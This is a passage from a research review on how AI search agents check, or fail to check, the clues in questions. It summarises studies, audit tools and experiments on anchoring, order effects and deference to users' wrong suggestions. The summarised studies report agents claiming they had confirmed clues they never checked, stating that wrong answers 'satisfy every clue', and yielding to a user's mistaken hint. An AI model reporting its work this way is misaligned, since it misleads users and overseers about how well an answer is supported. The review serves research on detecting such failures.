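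Sang and colleagues offer some evidence that relying on memory is risky. They traced which searches supported each final answer and scored each run on how well its evidence was organised and how many clues it covered. They then tested how well the score separated right answers from wrong ones, using a scale on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they also marked runs down for using unsupported facts from memory in the searches behind the answer, the result rose from 0.779 to 0.840 on 70 parallel questions from WebWalker and from 0.830 to 0.856 on 25 parallel questions from DeepSearchQA.

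Their work also supports judging clues against the final answer, as the ledger does. On BrowseComp, counting the clues that appeared in any search was no better than chance at picking out correct runs (0.459), while counting the clues along the main chain of evidence leading to the answer scored 0.764. An agent can therefore search for every clue and still be wrong if its findings concern candidates it later drops.

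However, the two methods measure different things. Sang and colleagues record whether the searches behind an answer used a clue, not whether the answer satisfies it. The Bruno Mars run scored well on their measure even though the agent had found facts that contradicted clues in the question. In the ledger, those clues would have counted as refuted.

### Evidence from other and newer agents

The only known version of the study by Ko and colleagues dates from 7 February 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated its measurements on newer models. Most of its agents are systems from 2025, and the best answered 56.7% of the questions correctly. Today's leading models answer about nine in ten BrowseComp questions correctly.

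Higher accuracy limits only the underverified answers that are wrong. An agent that answers 90% of questions correctly can give wrong, underverified answers to at most 10%, but any share of its correct answers could also be underverified. The larger ReAct agent shows that when accuracy and verification change, one can rise while the other falls.

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* introduces SeekBench, a benchmark that evaluates search runs step by step and is based on 190 expert-annotated runs with more than 1,800 steps. *DoGBench* (2026), a study of agents that write software documentation, cites SeekBench's finding that agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. This is within the range of 52.1% to 94.9% that Ko and colleagues found for their trained agents, but the two studies used different questions and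 standards for what counts as enough evidence.

For models released in 2026, the closest evidence comes from failed runs. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 wrong-answer runs from eight agents, including GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and assigned each failure one main cause. In 27.2% of runs, the agent mishandled its candidates, for instance by settling early on one that fitted only the most noticeable clues. In another 19.1%, it accepted a candidate despite evidence that a clue failed, which is close to overlooked refutation.

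They also found that the causes of failure shift as agents search more. Never looking for the decisive evidence caused 29% to 33% of failures among the agents that searched least, and 16% to 19% among those that searched most. In the second group, the two errors with candidates and clues caused more than half of the failures. This resembles the move away from premature exit in the ledger study. But Liang and colleagues included only wrong answers, so their figures do not show how often a 2026 model gives a right answer without checking every clue.

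Lee and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they gave their Korean questions to 2026 models such as GPT-5.5. They call it "candidate capture", where the model commits to a plausible candidate too early, searches only for material about it, and treats the remaining clues as met. In one run, the model should have identified a television drama before looking for a song from its soundtrack. Instead, it started from the song clues, fixed on the drama *My Lawyer, Mr. Jo* and returned the wrong song, taken from that drama's soundtrack. Lee and colleagues do not report how often this happens. Dayoon Ko, the lead author of the ledger study, also co-authored this one, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

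*GroundedVDR* (2026) compares agents' accuracy with the evidence they found on questions that require them to combine a video with web research. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading 2026 model, had the highest accuracy, answering 76.0% of the questions correctly, but it recovered only 32.0% of the facts from the web that the questions called for. No other agent recovered more. The gap suggests that strong models still reach many right answers without collecting all the expected evidence. The 32.0% is a share of facts, so it differs from Ko and colleagues' underverified answer rate, which counts answers with at least one unsupported clue.

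## Where errors enter recorded search runs

A run can go wrong long before the agent gives its answer. For *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), experts read 2,790 recorded runs and marked the passages in which the agent made a harmful error. They found at least one in 67.7% of all runs, and in 36.9% of the runs that ended with the right answer. Unlike the Epistemic Ledger, which goes through the clues in a question, this audit goes through the agent's steps, so it also catches errors that have nothing to do with a clue, such as a wrong calculation.

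### How the experts marked errors

The runs came from 465 tasks, 200 of them BrowseComp questions and the rest from two other tests for AI agents, GAIA and XBench. Three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) attempted every task under two frameworks, MiroFlow and OAgent, which are software that carries out the model's searches and returns the results. Some tasks involved images or calculations, so the percentages cover research agents' errors in general, not only failures to check every clue.

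Raw logs are long and full of retries and technical messages, so the researchers divided each run into spans, stretches of consecutive steps with a single aim, such as listing candidates or checking a date. A new span begins when the agent changes what it is looking for, which candidates it is considering, or what it is trying to verify.

Two language models from different developers first proposed spans that might contain errors. Two human experts then read the whole run, accepted or rejected each proposal, and added errors the models had missed. Seven experts shared this work, and each spent more than 300 hours on it.

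A span counts as an error if the agent makes, relies on or repeats a judgement that is mistaken, unsupported, contradicted or premature, and that judgement affects the path to the answer. Trying out a weak candidate is not an error unless the agent starts to treat it as settled. Failed searches and mistakes that the agent later corrects do not count as errors either.

The experts could see the correct answer while they worked. This helped them recognise wrong turns, but it may also have made them quicker to find fault with runs that ended badly.

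### Errors in failed and successful runs

Of the failed runs, 97.3% contained at least one error. Together with the other two percentages, this implies that about half of all runs failed and that roughly 500 runs reached the right answer despite an error.

In one of those successful runs, the question asked for the title of an essay that a history PhD candidate wrote in 2008. One clue was that the writer gave seven academic talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. The main agent passed the search for these talks to a second agent, which reported that the historian Alexis Peri matched the count of seven. The log contains no searches by the second agent, and several of the talks it listed were not clearly about the siege. The main agent accepted the report anyway, wrote that it had confirmed the other clues too, and gave the right title.

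The second agent may have made searches that are missing from the log. An auditor or a user checking the answer can't tell whether a search was never made or was made but not recorded.

Wang and colleagues also sorted the spans by what the agent was doing. Errors appeared in 2.9% of the spans where the agent searched for sources, 60.5% of those where it chose between candidates, and 51.8% of those where it wrote its final answer. Part of this difference follows from the definition of an error, which allows an agent to look into a weak candidate but not to settle on one. A wrong final answer will also usually count as an error, and about half of the runs failed, so a rate near 50% for final answers is to be expected.

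These rates don't show that the agents searched well. An agent may choose badly because its searches never found a better candidate, and the error would still fall in the span where it made the choice.

### A snooker match chosen too early

One failed run began with a question about the total number of points in a snooker match played before 2022. The correct answer was 1,419. Some clues described both players' high-scoring turns, or breaks. According to other clues, the losing player had turned professional between 2010 and 2017, and the referee had become an international referee in a December.

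The agent looked at several tournaments and then wrongly picked the 2021 UK Championship final, in which Zhao Xintong beat Luca Brecel.

| Span | What the agent did | Did the experts mark an error? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picked out the 2021 final before checking it against the clues | Yes |
| 2 | Collected scores and statistics for that match | No |
| 3 | Called the match a strong candidate and looked up when Zhao turned professional | Yes |
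| 4–6 | Searched for the month in which the referee gained international status | No |
| 7 | Found no such month, and used Zhao's year to satisfy the clue about the loser | Yes |
| 8 | Finished with the same match although several clues remained open | Yes |

Zhao turned professional in 2016, which is within the range, but the clue is about the losing player and Zhao won. The agent had the information that contradicted the clue, yet counted the clue as satisfied. It was reasonable to search for the referee, since that clue was still unconfirmed, but the agent did not reconsider its choice of match when those searches failed.

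The error in span 1 is harder to be sure of. The experts had to decide whether the agent had already committed to the 2021 final or was still trying it out, and they knew the match was wrong. If the same step had led to the right match, it might have looked like a sensible first guess.

### Which faults go with failure

To classify the errors, the researchers had three language models explain in their own words why each marked span was wrong. They condensed the explanations into 4,631 short descriptions, then merged these into 18 error types, first with a model and then by hand. Each error got exactly one type.

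Several of the error types concern candidates and clues. "Constraint check omission" is a missed check, and "constraint semantics error" is a mistake about what a clue means. "Overanchoring" is the label for anchoring. A "candidate scope error" is a mistake about which candidates are in play. In one run, for example, the agent had to identify the fruits in a painting, and the right answer was pears and bananas. It found a partial description that mentioned watermelon, pears and lemons, treated this as the full list, and later asserted that the painting contained no bananas.

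Gaps in the evidence were the most common fault, but runs with them were less likely to fail than runs with a missed check, a candidate scope error, anchoring or a misread clue.

A plausible reason for this is that an agent can lack evidence for a clue and still answer correctly if it has found the right person, as in the run about Alexis Peri. But if it has settled on the wrong person, it will fail however much evidence it gathers, unless it rejects that candidate.

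But the labels may account for some of the association. Experts are unlikely to describe an agent as anchored when its first candidate is right, so anchoring will tend to appear in failed runs even if sticking with the first candidate is often harmless. The difficulty of the question also matters, because when the right person is obscure, an agent is more likely to stay with a better-known candidate and also more likely to fail for other reasons. We therefore can't infer from the association how many of these runs would have succeeded if the agent had stayed open to other candidates.

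The mix of errors also varied by system, even though every system attempted the same tasks. GPT-5's first errors most often concerned evidence, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's leaned more towards the handling of clues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell between them. OAgent produced relatively more evidence errors than MiroFlow, so the framework, as well as the model, may affect which errors appear.

### DRIFT, an auditor that follows the agent's claims

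Reading runs by hand takes too long for everyday use. Wang and colleagues therefore built an automatic auditor called DRIFT, which sees only the question and the text of the spans. It works in three steps:

1. It lists the claims on which the agent's decisions rest, such as "this is the right match". For each claim, it records where the agent introduced it, where the agent first relied on it and which later spans used it.
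2. It looks in the run for evidence and rates the support for each claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting.
3. It flags the spans in which the agent committed itself to a poorly supported claim, built on it or put it in the final answer.

The third step keeps DRIFT from flagging every guess. An agent can search for a candidate's name without assuming that the candidate is correct. The guess becomes a problem when the agent treats it as a fact in its reasoning.

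The researchers built a test set, TELBench, from 1,000 of the runs that contained errors. Each run has about 12 spans. An auditor has to name the spans that the experts marked, and two scores measure how well it does.

The first is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged spans that are real errors) with recall (the share of real errors that the auditor flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

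In the snooker run, most models that simply read the log flagged only span 7, the mix-up between winner and loser. Their precision was 100%, but they found only one of the four errors, so their recall was 25% and their F1 was 40%. DRIFT found all four errors when it ran on Claude or DeepSeek.

The second score, first-error accuracy, is the share of runs in which the auditor identifies the earliest error. An auditor that flags only span 7 misses the earliest error, which is in span 1.

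The table compares DRIFT with the same model reading each whole run at once. The figures are from Wang and colleagues and cover all 1,000 runs.

| Model | F1, direct reading | F1, DRIFT | First error found, direct reading | First error found, DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.89 | 54.91 | 11.3% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.93 | 52.48 | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.46 | 50.51 | 10.3% | 23.7% |
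| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.01 | 48.41 | 15.7% | 19.9% |

F1 rose by 33 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while first-error accuracy rose by at most 13.4 points, with DeepSeek-V3.2. The paper's abstract gives the improvement in both scores as "up to 30 percentage points", which is roughly right for F1 but too high for first-error accuracy.

The best version of DRIFT missed the first error in about three-quarters of the runs. On the 400 runs classed as hard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with DRIFT found the first error only 12% of the time. An auditor like this can flag an unreliable answer for the user, but it often can't identify the step the agent should go back to.

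More computing power alone doesn't explain DRIFT's advantage. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, DRIFT processed about 22,600 tokens (the pieces of text a model handles) per run, compared with 14,300 for a direct reading. Claude Code, a coding agent the researchers adapted as another auditor, used 41,000 and reached an F1 of only 29.77. When the researchers added DRIFT's three steps one at a time, the list of claims brought the largest gain.

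Every run in the test set contains an error, so the scores don't show how often DRIFT would flag an error in a run that has none. DRIFT's list of claims could also leave out a clue that the agent never mentioned. The Epistemic Ledger avoids this problem because it takes its clues from the question.

### How SearchAtlas traces evidence to the answer

An agent can search for a clue and then not use what it finds. Sang and colleagues' SearchAtlas method tracks this by turning a run into a graph. The points in the graph are the question, each search, the model's memory and the final answer. Arrows between them show where the content of each search and of the answer came from.

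| Arrow | Meaning |
|---|---|
| From the question to a search | The query uses a clue from the question |
| From a search to a later search or the answer | The agent uses a fact that the earlier search returned |
| From a failed search to a later search | The agent tries again after finding nothing useful |
| From memory to a search or the answer | The agent uses something that neither the question nor its searches supplied |

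An ordinary program first extracts the queries, results and opened pages from the log, and flags failed searches and clues that appear word for word in a query. A language model then goes through the queries one at a time and identifies which earlier results supplied their content. If several earlier searches returned the same fact, the method keeps only as many links to those searches as it needs to explain the query. It then splits the final answer into names, dates and other facts, and traces them in a similar way.

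The researchers checked the graphs against 100 that people had drawn from the same runs. With GPT-5.2, the method reached an average F1 of 0.860 for the arrows. It did better on arrows from the question to a search (0.957) than on arrows that carry evidence (0.769). Splitting up the work was essential, since GPT-5.2 reached an F1 of only 0.072 when it had to draw a whole graph in one go.

These scores measure how well the method matches what a person can see in the log. If a remembered fact shaped the agent's choice of query but left no trace in the log, neither the method nor the human annotators could have drawn the arrow between them.

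### Why the place of a clue matters

Sang and colleagues used the graphs to compare two ways of counting clues. The first counts a clue if it appears in any search during the run, and the second counts it only if it appears in a search that contributes to the answer. A search contributes if it is on the longest chain leading to the answer, for sequential questions, or if it directly supports the answer, for parallel questions.

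They judged each count by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct run has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong run by the same agent, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, an agent with three correct and four wrong runs has 12 pairs of one correct and one wrong run. If the correct run has the higher score in nine pairs and the lower score in the other three, the AUC is 0.75.

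| Questions | Clue appears in any search | Clue contributes to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (sequential) | 0.459 | 0.764 |
| WebWalker (parallel) | 0.568 | 0.680 |

On BrowseComp, the first count is no better than chance, partly because agents search for clues about candidates they later drop. Harder questions may also lead to longer runs, which give the agent more chances to mention each clue without getting closer to the answer.

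The difference is smaller for parallel questions. Their clues all describe the answer itself, so a search for one is less likely to end up on a side branch. Even for these questions, the second count ranks the correct run higher only about two times in three.

Both counts favor the agent because they use automatic word matching to decide whether a query contains a clue. A query that combines a candidate's name with "regional literary prize" would count even if the results showed that the candidate never won one.

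### Well-organised runs with the wrong answer

The full SearchAtlas score combines the clues that contribute to the answer with how much the agent relied on memory and whether the evidence has the right shape, which is a single chain for sequential questions and direct support for parallel ones. When the researchers ranked the BrowseComp runs by this score, the agents had answered correctly in 8.4% of the bottom third and 55.6% of the top third. Higher-scoring runs were therefore more often correct, but more than four in ten runs in the top third were still wrong.

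The Bruno Mars run is one of these. The agent turned the clues into a coherent series of searches that led to its answer, and the contradictions it had found did not lower the score.

Out of 1,350 runs, Sang and colleagues examined 100 in which the score and the result disagreed. In 68 of them, the score was high but the answer was wrong. The agent built on Qwen3-32B, which also produced the Bruno Mars run, accounted for 32 of those 68. In the remaining 32 of the 100 runs, the score was low but the answer was right, for example because the agent had repeated nearly the same query many times or had relied on a remembered fact that happened to be true.

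How reliably a high score indicates a correct answer also depends on the agent. In the top-scoring fifth of each agent's runs on sequential questions, Tongyi DeepResearch was right 94.3% of the time and the Qwen3-32B agent only 20%.

The score correctly predicted whether an answer was right 77.6% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.2 did after reading the full log (73.8%). The comparison is a little uneven because the researchers set the score's cut-off for each agent using other runs whose results they knew, while GPT-5.2 had no such examples.

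### Searches spent on the wrong candidate

Another way to look for confirmation bias is to count an agent's searches about wrong candidates. In *Lost in the Maze*, Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025) labelled a run as biased if at least half of its queries focused on wrong candidates because of misleading early signs. They used fixed rules and a language model to label runs on a random sample of 300 BrowseComp questions. All the agents used OpenAI's o3 model and had similar budgets.

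| Agent | Right answer | Confirmation bias | Right answer found but not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.0% | 9.3% | 0.7% |
| Search-o1 | 48.3% | 9.3% | 26.0% |
| Hugging Face Open Deep Research | 20.0% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| SLIM | 56.0% | 9.7% | 30.7% |

SLIM is the researchers' own agent. It sees only short search results until it chooses a page to open, and it regularly summarises its progress to save space. Hugging Face Open Deep Research uses one agent to manage another that does the searching.

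The rate of confirmation bias was below 10% for all four agents, although their accuracy ranged from 7% to 56%. Partial matches could still have been common. An agent that accepts the first plausible person after a few general searches may never spend half its queries on that person, so it wouldn't count as biased. An agent that spends most of its queries carefully testing a wrong candidate would count as biased, even if it rejected that candidate and went on to find the right one.

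The last column may be a better measure of missed opportunities. SLIM came across the right answer but didn't use it in 30.7% of all runs, or about seven in ten of its failed runs. In some of these runs, the name may have appeared only in passing on a page about something else.

Yen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question that asks for the full birth name of someone who took a job as a coordinator in 2012, had a child born in the United States and released a first single between 2010 and 2015. The right person was the Kenyan actor Nick Mutuma. The agent repeatedly searched for actresses from the Philippines and didn't use Mutuma's Wikipedia page when it turned up. One of the final answers in their paper names the Filipino singer Angeline Quinto and says that she "satisfies every clue", although nothing in the run supported two of the answer's four statements.

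### Questions that no candidate can satisfy

Questions that have no correct answer can show whether agents check every clue. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) made such questions by taking ones with a known answer and changing a detail, such as a date, so that nothing fit every clue. An agent that checked the altered clue should have reported that it found no answer.

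The 25 altered questions are part of DeepHalluBench, a set of 100 tasks for finding unsupported statements in research runs. The set also contains 25 BrowseComp questions that do have an answer. Six agents tried each of these 50 questions twice and got credit if either attempt was right.

| Agent | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 12% | 0% |
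| OpenAI | 28% | 28% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 32% |
| Qwen | 0% | 72% |
| Grok | 24% | 8% |
| Salesforce | 0% | 80% |

Gemini's agent correctly rejected none of the altered questions. The agents from Salesforce and Qwen rejected most of them, but they also failed to answer any of the answerable questions. They may have rejected the altered questions only because they gave up easily, so a high figure in the last column does not prove that an agent checked the clues.

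The scores are low partly because the researchers ran two other agents on a larger pool of questions and kept the ones that led to the most errors. The products in the table date from 2025, so their current versions may do better.

### Pages found early and pages found late

Zhan and colleagues also measured when agents found the material they used. They split the retrieved pages into passages of 15 sentences and had an automatic checker match the passages to the agents' statements. They counted a passage as used if it supported at least one statement.

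The agents used far more of what they found early in a run than of what they found later. They also tended to neglect more of the relevant material in the later stages, even when the pages they found had become more relevant. Zhan and colleagues call this the "Anchor Effect" and suggest that agents may ignore new information once early findings fill their working text.

The Anchor Effect concerns which passages support the agent's statements, whether or not they are about a wrong candidate, whereas the confirmation bias that Yen and colleagues counted concerns what the agent searches for. An agent could rely heavily on its first few pages and be right because those pages were about the right person. It could also find a wrong candidate halfway through a run and search only for that candidate from then on, which would be confirmation bias without any preference for early pages.

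The Anchor Effect may have causes other than a preference for early pages. The first pages often supply the basic facts, while later searches may need only one passage to fill in a single missing detail. An early passage can also support more statements than a late one because more of the run follows it.

The same problem affects the finding that errors early in a run tend to cause more errors later. Zhan and colleagues traced which unsupported statements seemed to rest on earlier ones. For the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to others came in the first third of the run. But an early error has more steps after it, so it has more chances to lead to another even if it is no more harmful than a late one.

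Repetition seemed to matter as well as timing. The researchers grouped passages with similar content. Among the quarter of groups most relevant to the question, the agents ignored 83.6% of the small groups and 74.4% of the large ones. A group counted as used if the agent drew on any passage in it, so large groups would have had an advantage even if agents picked passages at random. If agents do favour repeated information, a single page that contradicts a popular candidate could easily go unused.

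To separate a preference for early pages from these other explanations, researchers would have to give an agent the same pages in a different order.

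## Experiments that change the order of results or suggest a wrong answer

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave agents the same question and the same documents and changed only the starting conditions: the order of the first search results, an answer suggested by the user, or a record of earlier searches. A paired experiment like this can show that a starting condition changes the answer, which an audit of recorded runs cannot.

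### Invented documents and limited searches

Xiao and Yu wrote a program that generated 1,000 collections of documents about fictional people, events and organisations, so the models could not know the answers from training. Each collection has 19 to 29 documents, each typically 17 or 18 words long. The program labelled each document with the candidate it supports, so the researchers could see when an agent's searches returned counter-evidence and whether the agent opened it.

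Agents could run a keyword search, which returned up to three titles with short snippets, or open a document in full. Each search or opening used one call. Agents had 3 calls in the test of result order, 8 in the test of suggested answers and 12 in the test of earlier work, after which they had to answer.

The experiments tested ten models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Luna and Sol), and the Chinese models Qwen3-Next, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5. Each model tried up to 200 collections in each version of a test. A language model from a different family graded the final answers as right, wrong or "no choice".

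### Swapping the first two results

One question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. In its collection, three documents name Ines Ashdown, the right answer, and two name Maren Morrow. The first search always returned the same three documents: a bulletin that names Morrow, a set of recollections that names Ashdown, and an unrelated biography. The bulletin came first and the recollections second in one version, and the order of these two was reversed in the other.

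The table shows how much more often each model gave the wrong candidate's name when that candidate's document came first. The refusal column covers both versions, and the last column covers only the runs with the wrong document first.

| Model | Increase in wrong candidate's name | Refused to choose | Wrong name despite opening the right document |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 points | 21% | 66% |
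| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 points | 8% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 points | 53% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 points | 41% | 41% |
| Opus 5 | 26.0 points | 3% | 0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 points | 64% | 12% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 points | 67% | 16% |
| Sonnet 5 | 15.0 points | 14% | 34% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 points | 89% | 4% |

All nine increases are statistically significant. Fable 5 is not in the table because it returned many empty responses. The estimate for Fable 5 was 9.6 points, but the true figure could be anywhere from −8.5 to 28.5, depending on what the missing answers would have been.

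Opus 5 and MiniMax M2.5 reached the wrong name in different ways. Opus 5 opened the document supporting the right name in 58 of its 200 runs, and it never gave the wrong name in those. In the other 142 runs, it gave the wrong name 43% of the time. MiniMax M2.5 nearly always opened that document but still gave the wrong name two-thirds of the time.

The count of wrong names is slightly too high because it includes some wrong answers that only mentioned the wrong candidate. After Xiao and Yu removed the miscounted answers they found in a partial check, the effect for Opus 5 fell from 26 to 23 points.

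Swapping the documents changed no model's refusal rate by more than about seven points, so refusals don't explain the order effect. They do limit its size. GLM-5 refused to choose in 89% of its runs, so the order of the documents could affect its answer only in the few where it gave a name. Refusing could also be the sensible response. In one Stellenbrook run, Haiku 4.5 used its three calls to search, open the bulletin and then open the recollections. With no calls left to look for a third source, it reported that the two disagreed.

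The small budget may therefore have made the order matter more than it would in a normal search. An earlier version of the experiment checked the limit only once per turn, so agents could exceed it by making several calls at once. The order effect for Opus 5 was 7 points in that version and 36 in a later one that enforced the limit on every call. The other models' effects changed by at most 8 points, so a tight budget can't be the whole explanation. In both versions, the first page did not always contain the same documents in the two conditions, so Xiao and Yu base their main results on the cleaner swap.

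### Supplying all the evidence at once

Xiao and Yu also tested the models without search, putting all five documents about the two candidates into the prompt in full. The first document was for either the wrong candidate or the right one. Nine of the ten models showed no detectable order effect, and Qwen3-Next showed one of 7.5 points.

Several things changed at once, so the comparison doesn't establish that searching makes models more sensitive to order. A model that sees all five documents can count three for Ashdown and two for Morrow, while an agent that opens only the top two results has one for each. The model that sees all five also doesn't have to use calls to open them. Xiao and Yu make the same point and treat the comparison as a reference, not as a test of equal difficulty.

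The models showed no order effect, but they did not necessarily answer well. Even with all the information available, GLM-5 refused to choose in 140 of 200 cases when the wrong document came first and in 127 when the right one came first.

### Suggesting a wrong answer

The second test looked for confirmation bias. One question was who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three records from the time support Dagny Vantiel, the right answer, and three later ones credit Maren Corvane. In one version, the user asked only the question. In the other, the user added that they thought the answer was Maren Corvane but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check.

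An agent that gives the wrong name after this suggestion may have failed at any of three stages. Its searches may not have returned the counter-evidence, it may have seen the counter-evidence in the results without opening it, or it may have opened it and still answered wrongly. In their number game, Jhaveri and colleagues studied only how models select evidence, while these three stages also cover how an agent uses it.

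The table gives the accuracy each model lost when the user suggested the wrong answer. The other two columns show how often the search results contained at least one piece of counter-evidence and how often the agent opened one. Both columns give the rate without the suggestion first, then the rate with it.

| Model | Accuracy lost | Counter-evidence in results | Counter-evidence opened |
|---|---|---|---|
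| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 points | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 points | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 points | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 points | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 points | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 points | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | None detected | 75.5% → 75.5% | 73.5% → 75.0% |
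| Sonnet 5 | None detected | 79.5% → 80.5% | 76.5% → 78.0% |
| Opus 5 | None detected | 77.0% → 79.0% | 76.5% → 77.0% |

For the two GPT-5.6 models, the main problem was retrieval. After the suggestion, their searches returned counter-evidence much less often. When the searches did return it, the models nearly always opened it, and Sol never gave the suggested name in the 66 runs in which it had opened counter-evidence.

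The counter-evidence usually appeared in Qwen3-Next's results. When it did, the model opened it in about three-quarters of runs without the suggestion and 39% of runs with the suggestion.

MiniMax M2.5 mostly found and opened the counter-evidence but was still more likely to be wrong. Among the runs in which it opened some, the share that ended with the wrong name rose from 23% to 45%. That share rose from 1% to 25% for GLM-5 and from 5% to 18% for Haiku 4.5. MiniMax also opened counter-evidence seven percentage points less often, so part of its loss could come from failing to open it. Xiao and Yu attribute a model's loss to retrieval or opening only if the rate at that stage fell by at least 20 points. Otherwise, they attribute it to what happens after opening.

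Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 were one or two points more accurate with the wrong suggestion than without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They opened counter-evidence about as often in both versions and almost never gave the suggested name afterwards. Xiao and Yu left Fable 5 out because it returned many more empty responses in one version than in the other.

The right remedy depends on the stage at which an agent fails, because an instruction to open more documents can't help an agent whose searches never return the right ones. When Xiao and Yu tested two corrective instructions, some models became more accurate, but MiniMax M2.5 opened more counter-evidence and became less accurate.

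### Deference to the user

The suggestion came from a user, so the agents may have been deferring to the user, or trusting that the user knew something, rather than protecting a belief of their own. In a further version, Xiao and Yu asked agents to state their own first hypothesis before searching. This changed accuracy by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and the only statistically significant change was an improvement, for GLM-5. The result is consistent with deference but doesn't settle the question. Because the people are fictional, an agent's own guess would seldom match the wrong candidate in the documents, so the documents would give it less support.

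When the user suggested the correct name, accuracy rose by 2.0 to 30.5 points. GPT-5.6 Luna gained the most, and it also lost the most when the suggested name was wrong.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) varied who appeared to suggest a wrong answer. The study gave wrong hints on BrowseComp-Plus questions to two search agents, built on the models Qwen3.5 and Nemotron. Each hint was usually a wrong answer that the same model had given from memory. The agents ended up with the hinted answer in 20.3% of runs when the user offered it and in 14.7% when it appeared as the assistant's own earlier guess.

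The two hints had slightly different wording, though. When Pagadala and colleagues attributed the assistant's exact sentence to the user, the average difference disappeared. Qwen3.5 followed the user's hint seven points more often than the assistant's, and Nemotron followed it seven points less often. The test used 100 questions per model, which is too few to rule out a real effect of the speaker in either direction.

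Stronger pressure from the user had a clearer effect. In an experiment without search, Pagadala and colleagues gave four models passages that contained the right answer, then had the user claim to be certain of a wrong answer and ask the model to confirm it. Compared with runs without this hint, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss-120b, but only by 3.5 for Qwen3.5 and 2.4 for Google's Gemma 4. Of the questions that gpt-oss-120b had answered correctly without the hint, it gave no answer to 34 and agreed with the user on 19 when the hint was added. An agent under pressure can therefore lose a right answer without adopting the wrong one. The pressure in Xiao and Yu's test was much milder, because the user was unsure and asked for a check.

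### Searches that repeat the suggested name

A simpler explanation for the retrieval losses is that the agents searched for the suggested name. The share of queries containing that name rose from 14% to 79% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 15% to 68% for Sol. It rose only from 16% to 29% for Opus 5 and fell slightly for MiniMax M2.5.

The search tool ranked documents by matching words and returned at most three. Each collection had three documents that supported the wrong candidate, so a search for "Tannerholt Meridian Tables" together with "Maren Corvane" could return only documents crediting Corvane and leave out the ones crediting Vantiel.

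Searching for a candidate's name is a useful positive test only if a wrong candidate would probably fail it. Here the collection contained documents that supported the wrong candidate, so a search for its name was bound to find support. The question itself, without a name, was the better query. Xiao and Yu note that their data can't separate a preference for confirming evidence from the mechanical effect of repeating a name in a keyword search. A search engine that also ranks pages by meaning, or returns more than three pages, might find some of the missing counter-evidence.

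The other two explanations fit this test less well. An agent that chose its calls well could run two searches and open all six documents about the candidates within its eight calls. Refusals also explain little of the drop in accuracy. In the six models that lost accuracy, wrong answers rose by 10.7 to 43.5 points, while refusals changed by between −0.5 and 4.6 points.

### Continuing down a dead end

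The third test examined whether agents keep following a wrong line of search because they have already put work into it. Psychologists call this tendency the sunk-cost effect.

One question asks which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead to the answer, Cobalt Laboratories, through a delegation and its leader, Dagny Hollman. Another set leads from the organising committee to a different person and company, and never connects to the answer.

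Before the agent began, Xiao and Yu put ten searches along the dead end in its record, as if the agent had made them. They compared this with an empty record and with a neutral one, which had ten searches on unrelated documents and about the same total length. They counted an agent as switching if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the productive route.

Qwen3-Next switched in every run with an empty record, in 87% of runs with the neutral record and in 23.5% with the dead-end record. A long record of irrelevant work therefore accounts for 13 points of the drop, and the content of the dead end accounts for the other 63.5. Much of the drop appeared after only two dead-end searches. Seven other models switched 3.6 to 17.4 points less often with the dead-end record than with the neutral one. MiniMax M2.5 always switched. Fable 5 was not tested because its safety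 filter blocked the made-up search records.

Describing the same searches as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's made no detectable difference for any model, which makes the results look less like the human effect. An agent reluctant to waste its own effort should switch more after someone else's work, but the estimate for Qwen3-Next was that it switched less.

The wording of the request could also explain the result. After the ten searches, the user told the agent to continue investigating from where it had left off. An agent given the dead-end record would keep investigating the wrong company if it followed this instruction literally.

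Agents also behaved differently when they did the searching themselves. In a further trial, Xiao and Yu left the record empty and arranged for the first five searches to favour the dead end. Qwen3-Next usually stopped early instead of continuing to pursue the dead end. It reached a normal search in only 25 of 200 runs, and switched away from the dead end in 24 of those 25. Opus 5 reached a normal search in 199 runs and switched in 85% of them.

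A switch is also only a start. The agent still has to follow the remaining links to reach the right answer.

### From single facts to several clues

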